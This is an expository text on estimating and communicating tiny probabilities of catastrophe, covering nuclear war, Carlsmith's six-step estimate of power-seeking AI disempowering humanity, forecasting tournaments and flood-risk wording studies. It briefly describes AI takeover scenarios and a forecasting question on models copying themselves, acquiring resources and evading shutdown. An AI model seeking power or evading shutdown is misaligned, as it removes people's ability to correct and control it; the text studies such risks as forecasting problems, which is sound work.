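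Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines history, expert views and forecasts to estimate the chance at about 0.38% a year. J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist, doubts that even rough comparison classes exist, but would raise the figure to 0.65% because relations between the two countries have become less stable. At these rates, the chance of at least one exchange over 30 years is about 11% or 18%.

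A rough estimate may be enough for some purposes. In Scouras's collection *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Martin Hellman says that a yearly rate of one in 100 million would be acceptable, since it is comparable to the chance of an asteroid impact that causes extinction. At 1% a year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war. The record is enough to reject the lower rate. Even if the Cuban crisis had only a 1 in 100 chance of leading to nuclear war, as Bundy estimated, and there was no other danger in 77 years, the average risk would be about 1 in 7,700 a year.

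For an AI catastrophe, the estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. One class is past technologies that people feared would end the world, none of which did. Another is cases in which a more intelligent species met a less intelligent one, such as humans and chimpanzees, whose fate humans now largely control. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, finds this comparison suggestive but weak. Chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

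### Multiplying the steps

Even if a disaster has never happened, some of the steps that could lead to it may have. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of diagram that engineers use to break a disaster into such steps. A *fault tree* begins with the disaster, such as a melted reactor core, and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. An *event tree* begins with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and works forwards, branching on whether each safety system succeeds or fails. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of both.

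Suppose a reactor has two backup cooling pumps, and each fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million times. But the pumps may stand in the same basement, where a flood could disable both. If such shared causes account for one in 20 of each pump's failures, they alone disable both pumps once in every 20,000 times. Assuming independence would then underestimate the chance of losing both pumps by a factor of about 50.

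The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines "common cause failures" as multiple component failures from shared root causes. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, keeps a database of them, so engineers can estimate how often they occur.

Independence is only a shortcut. The general rule for a chain is to give each step its probability *supposing that all the earlier steps have happened*:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

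This is always true. The difficulty is in supplying the conditional probabilities, especially when nobody has records of the later steps.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to the danger that AI systems will take power from humans. He wanted to estimate the chance of a specific catastrophe by 2070, a date he and many of his readers could expect to live to see.

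| Step, by 2070 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how gaining power would help them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
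| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith puts the fifth step at 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still short of the loss of all human control. He thinks the world might still "get its act together" at that point, but he wouldn't count on it. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for takeovers that don't follow all six steps.

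In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives no new figures for the individual steps, but faster AI progress can't easily explain the whole change, because the product would rise only to 7.9% even if the first step were certain. He had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the later steps.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could credibly claim to know the probability of the third step to within ten points. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and his low and high values for the steps produced totals from about 1% to about 40%.

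Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thinks that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give an estimate that is too low. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* uses an example from the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives Trump a 1.6% chance of winning it. Once Trump had done four of the six, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

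Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says that a low estimate at the start may have been reasonable and that the mistake was in the later steps. Yudkowsky, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), argues that Silver kept picturing the world he already expected. He should have pictured a world in which Trump had surprised everyone four times, because whatever got Trump through those stages would probably help him again.

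The same mistake could affect Carlsmith's chain. Suppose the companies and governments developing AI are equally likely to be careless or careful. The third, fourth and fifth steps have chances of 60%, 85% and 60% if the developers are careless, and 20%, 45% and 20% if they are careful. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, as in the table, but the correct probability for the whole chain is 8.0% rather than 5.1%. If the third step happens, the developers are probably careless, which makes the next two steps more likely. Someone who estimated each step separately would miss this.

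Carlsmith had anticipated the objection. He also recognised that people hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so each additional step tends to lower the total. To check for this, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is weak evidence, because he was already used to the first version. But he seems right that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some events do need many things to go wrong. Silver's forecast is also a single example, and it became famous because it failed.

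*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns of the opposite error, in which listing many alternative routes to an outcome makes it seem too likely. If ten independent routes to disaster each have a 5% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening is about 40%. But if all ten depend on the same condition, the chance could be as low as 5%.

### Drawing the inputs at random

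A Monte Carlo calculation replaces each uncertain input with a range of values. A computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Japan's Earthquake Research Committee ran its Nankai model 100,000 times in this way.

For example, suppose a chain has three steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. One run in eight draws 90% for all three steps, which gives a total probability of 73%. Half of the runs give less than 1%. The average over all runs is 12.5%, the same as 50% × 50% × 50%.

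Someone who needs a single probability should use the 12.5%, because the average weights each possibility by how likely it is. But the average doesn't show that the danger is either very large or, more likely, quite small. This matters if research could show which is the case.

The 12.5% also depends on drawing the three inputs independently. If they rise and fall together, half the runs give 73% and half give 0.1%, so the average is 36.5%. Carlsmith sampled his own inputs and found that this narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, because a run seldom draws every value from the same end of its range. He warned that the method missed some of the correlations. A narrower range is an improvement only if the inputs are independent, and you can't check that by running the program more times.

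### When the argument itself may be wrong

None of these methods allows for a mistake in its own reasoning. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The experts behind it have really calculated the chance of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument,

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

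Suppose one in 1,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe if this argument is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first half of the formula still comes to about one in a billion, but the second half comes to one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

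One in 1,000 probably understates the chance that the experts are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Particle physicists may be more careful, but physicists have also made serious mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

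The chance of the catastrophe if the argument fails is much harder to estimate. If it were also one in a billion, the correction would change nothing. Ord and colleagues accept that dropping a pencil could conceivably end the world, but nobody knows how it would, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to. Their correction matters when there is a conceivable mechanism for the catastrophe and the safety argument is the main reason for dismissing it.

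Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, physicists calculated that the chance that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they were estimating. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument, which hadn't allowed for the fact that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected limit was lower than the original, so the flaw hadn't hidden any known danger, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

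*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN would cause a disaster. No one can be that certain of anything in physics. The analysis Mangano published with Steven Giddings was more convincing because it gave no number. They argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would have done visible damage long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approve of this layering because each argument still applies if the one before it fails. The layers help less, though, if they share a mistaken assumption.

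*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how society should treat warnings of disaster, points out that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are much larger than this. It therefore sets aside the usual worry that tiny chances of enormous harm would justify banning almost anything. With these larger probabilities, allowing for error also doesn't necessarily raise the estimate. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's 5% but sees a 30% chance that his argument is badly flawed. If a flaw would mean there is no danger, the estimate falls to 3.5%. If a flaw would mean the true danger is 20%, it rises to 9.5%.

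### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers call the combined use of trees, failure data and uncertainty ranges *probabilistic risk assessment*. Several groups have recently tried to adapt it to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method doesn't transfer easily. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates. A neural network has no comparable parts, and an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the diagram.

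Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors for broad bands of likelihood, such as ones spanning a factor of ten, instead of precise probabilities. The assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, trace how each might lead to harm, and record their assumptions. The bands avoid false precision, but assessors still choose them largely by judgement when a disaster has no precedent.

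In September 2026, after a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reviewed attempts to estimate the chance of events with few or no precedents. One method they describe, from Murray and colleagues (2025), estimates how often attackers start a given kind of attack, how likely they are to complete each step, and how much damage the attack does. Experts then judge how much AI changes each of these, guided by scores on standard tests. A Monte Carlo calculation combines the experts' ranges into an expected yearly damage. Barrett and colleagues have used the method for cyberattacks, where past incidents provide at least a rough starting point.

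Jackson and some of her co-workers proposed a *Bayesian network* instead, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table for each variable that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. The network represents shared causes explicitly, but the tables grow quickly. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 entries, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, such as attackers and defenders responding to each other.

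Most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Modelling these dependencies takes a lot of work, because five inputs have ten pairs that might be related and ten inputs have 45.

The totals are also probably too low, because they cover only the scenarios that someone has modelled. This is less of a problem for cyberattacks, where analysts have a detailed public catalogue of the steps attackers take. Nobody has compiled an equivalent for loss of control over AI, the kind of disaster whose probability Carlsmith estimated.

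Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past cases, as an insurer can check a flood model against decades of floods, and the model is meant to help prevent the event that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing individual parts of the model where data exist, checking which assumptions change the result most, and comparing several models built in different ways. Two models might produce very different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which safeguard would reduce it most.

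## Asking experts and the public for very small probabilities

Someone who breaks a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe into steps still has to estimate the probability of each step, and without records those estimates have to come from judgement. *Elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting such judgements. An organiser defines the event and the time window, picks the participants, gives them the same background material and collects their answers in private. The participants may then discuss their reasons and answer again. Organisers often report the median, which has half the answers above it and half below.

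Asking people for probabilities works fairly well for everyday political questions, where most answers lie between 5% and 95% and forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Very small probabilities are harder. Many people would use "1%" and "one in a million" to mean much the same thing, although the first is 10,000 times the second.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate and useful, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are generalists who have been highly accurate in tournaments on short-range questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

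The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams. In the last stage, they read another team's summary before giving their final answers. FRI paid prizes for arguments that teammates found useful.

FRI counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction, and the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the median superforecaster 9%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The gap was wider for extinction. FRI also put some of the questions to members of the public:

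| Median probability by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% |

Four months of argument changed few minds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, FRI's research director, said that the AI experts had initially put the probability of extinction from AI at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. The gap halved in percentage points, but the experts' final figure was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even this narrowing to persuasion, because participants were also following the news.

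*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they face little risk of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

The medians come only from people who volunteered and stayed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of how people answer such questions than of what experts think now.

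### Percentages and odds

The public answers in the table came from 912 college graduates, mostly in the UK and the US. Their answers fell between the experts' and the superforecasters', and Karger wondered whether FRI had learned anything by recruiting specialists.

FRI then surveyed the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

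An answer of 5% is 1 in 20, so the estimate for extinction from any cause had fallen by a factor of 750,000. Nobody can say whether this was because the new form asked for odds instead of a percentage, because it supplied examples, some of them of extremely rare events, or because respondents were answering for a second time. To separate these effects, FRI would have to randomly assign people to four groups, asking for either percentages or odds, with or without the examples.

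There is some evidence that the examples affected people's answers. When FRI removed the rarest example in later work, several people chose the rarest one left. Karger says these people may have a poor sense of small numbers, or may just be trying to say that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, their number is hardly an estimate.

The lower figure is hard to believe. Hellman's figure for an extinction-causing asteroid is about 1 in 100 million a year, or roughly 1 in 1.3 million by 2100. The respondents' estimate for extinction from *all* causes was less than a tenth of that.

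But the 5% isn't trustworthy either. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely, and who has to enter a percentage, will probably type a small whole number. For extinction through nuclear war, the public's medians were 1% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If these medians are taken literally, half of the risk through 2100 falls in the first eight years and none in the next twenty. Many people probably treated 1% as the smallest number available.

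Prominent officials can have the same trouble. Karger recalls a *New York Times* podcast in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about human extinction from AI. Asked whether there was no chance, she said "Not zero" and suggested about 15%.

As of September 2024, FRI hadn't tried the second form on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among them, since most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be large. If the second form lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% estimate for extinction from AI would become 0.03%.

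### Errors that mostly go one way

A person who thinks the chance of an event is 50% can err equally far in either direction, but at one in a million almost all the room for error is upwards. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes this as an end-of-scale effect, which leads people to overestimate low probabilities and underestimate high ones.

Suppose the true chance is one in a million, and 99 people out of 100 get it right while the last one answers 1%. The average of their answers is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too high. The others can't offset the mistake, because no one can answer below zero. The median is still one in a million, which is a good reason to report medians. But the median will also be wrong if more than half the group makes the same mistake, for example by rounding any smaller chance up to 1%.

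Adding more experts may not make their average forecast more reliable. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors appeared to be very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are common enough to dominate the average. His simulations show that an average of such numbers may never stabilize, no matter how many are included.

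Asking people about a very small probability can also change how they judge it. Morris says that people usually treat such probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. People who take a survey on extinction may therefore give it too much weight.

Individual answers in the tournament varied widely around the medians. On extinction from AI by 2100, the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of exactly zero. Since no probability can exceed 1, the lowest nonzero answer must have been at most about one in 100 billion. The argument of Ord and colleagues applies to whoever gave that answer, who would need to be almost impossibly sure of having made no mistake. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between one in 1,000 and near certainty.

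The disagreement also looks different depending on the window and on how one measures it:

| Extinction from AI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 | 0.02 |
| By 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 | 1.1 |
| By 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 | 2.6 |

As the window gets longer, the ratio between the two groups' estimates shrinks, but the gap in percentage points grows. The gap usually matters more in a cost-benefit analysis because it determines how much expected harm the groups disagree about.

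### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In 2023 FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence might change their minds. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Karger gives the initial figures as 25% and 0.1%.

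Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they largely understood each other's arguments by the end. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer together. The best of these was expected to close only about one percentage point of the initial 25-point gap. One question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of the danger would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

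The two sides gave similar answers to other questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. When FRI asked about the next 1,000 years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics gave 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about when AI becomes dangerous.

The sceptics' estimates support him up to a point. If the yearly risk were constant, a 30% risk over 1,000 years would imply about 2.7% by 2100, more than twenty times their estimate for that date. So they may expect most of the danger to come later. But the 1,000-year question also covered outcomes short of extinction, such as AI halving the population and causing a large drop in wellbeing, so the higher figure can't be attributed to the longer period alone.

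### Naming the year or naming the probability

Two kinds of question about timing are common. A fixed-year question asks for the probability that the event will have happened by a given year. A fixed-probability question asks for the year in which the probability reaches a given level, such as 10%.

Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to a fixed-year question, which asks for the probability by a given year, and a fixed-probability question, which asks for the year when the probability reaches a given level. For example, a person who sees a constant danger of 0.1% a year from 2026 should say that the chance is about 7% by 2100 and reaches 10% in about 2131. Few people have worked out their view in this way, so they form an answer when asked, starting from the number in the question. Being asked about 2050 makes that date seem relevant, while being asked about 10% makes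 it seem that the danger ought to reach that level at some point. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, fixed-year questions have tended to imply later arrival dates for advanced AI than fixed-probability questions.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, gave each respondent one of the two formats. The instructions for the fixed-year format explained what 0%, 50% and 100% mean, and that an event with a probability below 50% is more likely not to occur than to occur. This would help respondents who are unsure about percentages, but it wouldn't help them choose between 1% and 0.001%.

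Fixed-probability questions avoid that difficulty because the organiser supplies the probability, but they have a worse problem with events that may never happen. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe *ever* happening is 5% cannot name a year by which it reaches 10%. If the form requires a date, that person has to give a false answer. If the form allows "never" but the organiser leaves those answers out of the median, the group will look more worried than it is. The fixed-year question therefore seems safer for catastrophes that may never happen.

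### Making the questions easier to answer

One remedy is to ask people for comparisons with rare events whose frequency is known. Karger tried this with Luisa Rodriguez during their interview. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings were probably more dangerous and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

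The comparison raised and improved her answer, but she knew something about both bees and lightning. It's much harder to say whether human extinction is more or less likely than a lightning death. A list of mostly very rare events may also just lower people's answers. Including examples from across the scale should reduce this problem, but it won't make up for how little anyone knows about the chance of extinction.

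Researchers can at least use events with known rates to find out which formats work best. Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind for FRI in 2024. Karger said that some formats were producing more accurate answers than others, but he didn't know whether the result would hold up because there were only a few hundred participants so far. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) also proposes having forecasters practise estimating probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, where the organisers know the right answers.

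Another recommended technique, *reciprocal scoring*, rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. It is meant for questions that won't be settled for decades. In an experiment with 1,500 members of the public on questions about the near future, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves, and both groups were more accurate than people given no reward. The method gives people a reason to think hard about events as far off as 2100, but two groups can predict each other's answers perfectly and both be wrong about what will happen.

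It is not yet clear whether any of these methods work well enough. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), by Philip Tetlock, who pioneered research on superforecasters, and his colleagues, acknowledges that it is unclear how much their methods improve judgements of rare, high-impact events. The paper was a reply to Nassim Taleb and colleagues, who consider warning people about systemic risks more important than avoiding false alarms. Tetlock and his colleagues answer that it is unclear how anyone can justify extreme caution without a tacit judgement of probability. This seems right, since nobody takes precautions against everything imaginable. But the judgement may only need to be good enough to identify which dangers deserve attention.

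In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. That is about one such epidemic every 330 years, a rate that readers can compare with history. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 8.6%.

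A forecast for a single year is still hard to check, however. Even if the true risk were ten times higher than the experts estimated, there would be a 97% chance of 2028 passing without such an epidemic.

The study also used conditional questions. The median expert raised their estimate of the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists in a test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030. But when FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

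The participants had been wrong about the date, but their conditional forecast could still be used. Anyone who accepted both of the experts' figures now had a reason to move towards 1.5%, without waiting for another survey. Conditional questions can also be used to compare policies. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Either number may be too high or too low, but their ratio is probably more reliable if the same people make the same kind of error in both.

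Researchers can also ask about smaller losses that happen often enough to count, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does in its Automatic AI Risks Outlook. The 2022 tournament included some questions of this kind. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. Forecasters can learn from the results within a few years.

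It is less clear what we can learn about extinction from their results. When FRI checked the tournament's early questions, it found no meaningful relationship between the experts' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the long-term risks. Seismologists can estimate the rate of large earthquakes from the rate of small ones because the rate falls regularly as magnitude increases. Nobody has established a similar rule linking AI accidents that kill a few people to one that kills everyone.

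## How wording, number format and time window change what readers understand

A house beside a river has a 1% chance of flooding in any given year. An official warning its owner could give that figure, or could say that the house lies in the path of a "100-year flood", that it has a 26% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage, or that a flood this year is "very unlikely". All of these describe the same risk, but people react to them differently.

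### Floods that seem due

The United States adopted the 100-year flood as a standard largely for convenience. Congress passed the National Flood Insurance Act in 1968, and officials brought together about 50 experts to decide which land the programme should regulate. WisContext's *The '100-Year Flood' Concept Is Showing Its Age* (2017) quotes John Sheaffer, a hydrologist, who wrote that few rivers had a century of records but that the term had "a nice sound". Julie Kiang, a USGS hydrologist, told WisContext that people can relate to the number but may think that after one such flood, another won't happen for a hundred years.

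The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes an experiment by Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. They showed 243 students the flood levels of an imaginary creek. One group saw a level labelled "10-year flood", another saw the same level labelled with a 10% yearly chance, and a third saw it labelled only with the letter A. The researchers told some students in each group that a flood of this size had happened last year, and others that the last one was ten years ago. The students then marked how likely another flood was to happen soon on a line without numbers.

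If the chance of a flood is 10% every year, the date of the last flood doesn't affect it. But students who saw "10-year flood" thought another was more likely if the last had been ten years ago, which the researchers call the "flood is due" effect. Students who saw only the letter tended to think a flood was more likely if there had been one last year. The date had the least influence on students who saw percentages. In a second survey, of 803 people online, both effects were larger, and the percentage group showed neither.

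The students who saw only a letter may have reasoned soundly. Nobody had told them how often the creek floods, so a recent flood was some evidence that it floods often. The mistake is clearer in the return-period group, who had been given the rate.

The percentage group also overestimated the risk least, and was only slightly less concerned about the people living by the creek. This should reassure officials who fear that residents will ignore a small percentage. However, the students were judging a 10-year flood, and some had just read that the last one was exactly ten years ago, which probably encouraged them to think another was due. Few people know when their own river last had a 100-year flood, unless it was recent. In practice, the more common error may be the false comfort that Kiang describes.

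People also have trouble with return periods when they have to estimate them. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports a survey of people in areas at risk of flooding. Almost 15% chose "zero" when asked to pick a category for the probability of a flood, but 28% answered "never" when asked how often a flood would reach their home. Some who answered "never" may have meant "not while I live here".

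WaterConnect, a South Australian website on flood risk, calls "annual exceedance probability" the preferred term but uses "chance" for its own readers. Richard Vogel, a hydrologist at Tufts University, warns in EARTH Magazine's *The '100-year flood' fallacy* that people confuse the 1% chance of such a flood in one year with the 63% chance of at least one in a century.

### One car journey or forty thousand

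In the 1970s few American drivers wore seat belts, although most knew that belts save lives. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein suggested that drivers were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, these rates give a 1% chance of dying and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

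In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants managing an imaginary farm neglected small probabilities. They could insure against each of several hazards for $500, and the average loss from each hazard was $495. About 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, enough to make them lose the farm.

For the seat-belt study, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, and randomly gave them either the single-trip or the lifetime figures:

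| Response | Single-trip figures | Lifetime figures |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their seat-belt use | 10% | 39% |
| Favoured a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

These differences are large, but the groups read different advice as well as different figures. The single-trip group read that wearing a belt "is just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that it was "quite important". The study can't show how much of the effect came from the numbers and how much from the advice. It also measured what people expected to do rather than what they did, and Slovic and colleagues warned that thousands of safe journeys might gradually erase the effect.

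*The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* (Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher, 2006) reports two studies that found a similar effect for floods. People who were told the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who were told the risk over one year. In insurance games with real money, people also buy more cover when they see the chance of a loss over many years, even after several rounds of play. The general effect therefore seems fairly secure, though its size in daily life is less clear.

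Giving the chance over a longer period may raise perceived risk without improving understanding. In a third study, Keller and colleagues raised perceived risk by showing people photographs of houses in a flooded region, which contain no information about how often floods happen. Some readers may just be reacting to a bigger number. A 26% chance over 30 years is a yearly risk of 1%, while a 26% chance over 200 years is only 0.15% a year. A reader who ignores the period would find them equally alarming.

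A longer window also makes the risk look bigger without showing the added effort of avoiding it. The lifetime figures add up the injuries from 40,000 journeys, but the driver also has to fasten the belt 40,000 times, so the balance between effort and benefit is the same as for one trip. The better reason to use the longer window is that people can't easily weigh one chance in 3.5 million against a few seconds' effort. For a house, the natural window is the time the owner expects to live there.

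### Putting the risk at the end of the window

Readers often think an event is more likely towards the end of a time window. In *The Communication of Uncertain Scientific Advice During Natural Hazard Events*, Doyle, Johnston and colleagues (2011) surveyed 179 people, about half of them scientists and most of the rest in emergency management or related work. About 150 of them considered a volcano with a 68–88% chance of an explosive eruption in the next ten years and rated how likely an eruption was in particular years, on a seven-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "virtually certain".

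If the rate is constant, year 1 and year 10 are equally dangerous, and most participants rated them equally. But among those who read "*in* the next 10 years", 23 rated year 10 higher and only six rated it lower. Their average rating rose from 4.6 out of 7 for year 1 to 5.1 for year 10. Among those who read "*within* the next 10 years", 16 rated year 10 higher and eight rated it lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Doyle and colleagues suggested that "within" might correct the bias, but a clear result in one group and an unclear one in the other is weak evidence that the wordings have different effects.

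Many participants also seem to have made a bigger mistake by applying the ten-year figure to each year separately. A 68–88% chance over ten years is only about 11–19% for any single year, which counts as "unlikely" on the scale they were using. Yet about 60% of them rated an eruption in year 1 as "likely" or higher. Even year 15, which lies outside the window, received about the same average rating as year 1.

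Later studies found the late bias in other settings. McClure, Doyle and Velluppillai (2015), in *A tale of two cities*, asked 102 people in Wellington about the risk of a large earthquake over the next 50 years. The respondents rated the risk higher towards the end of that period. They may be right, since the danger on a fault may rise with time.

Aftershocks are a better test, since they become less frequent with time. The same researchers asked 98 people in Christchurch about the risk of a large aftershock within 12 months. Velluppillai (2013) reports in *Earthquake risk over time windows* that participants thought the risk rose slightly over the first three intervals of the year, when it should have been falling. McClure and colleagues report that the perceived risk then levelled off.

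The proposed remedy, using the word "within", has not held up well. In *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues also found the late bias in windows of less than a week, and "within" did not reduce it. In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes* (2020), they found that adding an "anchoring" statement, which draws attention to a nearer time such as the next 24 hours, reduced the bias for a one-week forecast but not for a one-year forecast. According to the NZ Herald, around 200 people were surveyed.

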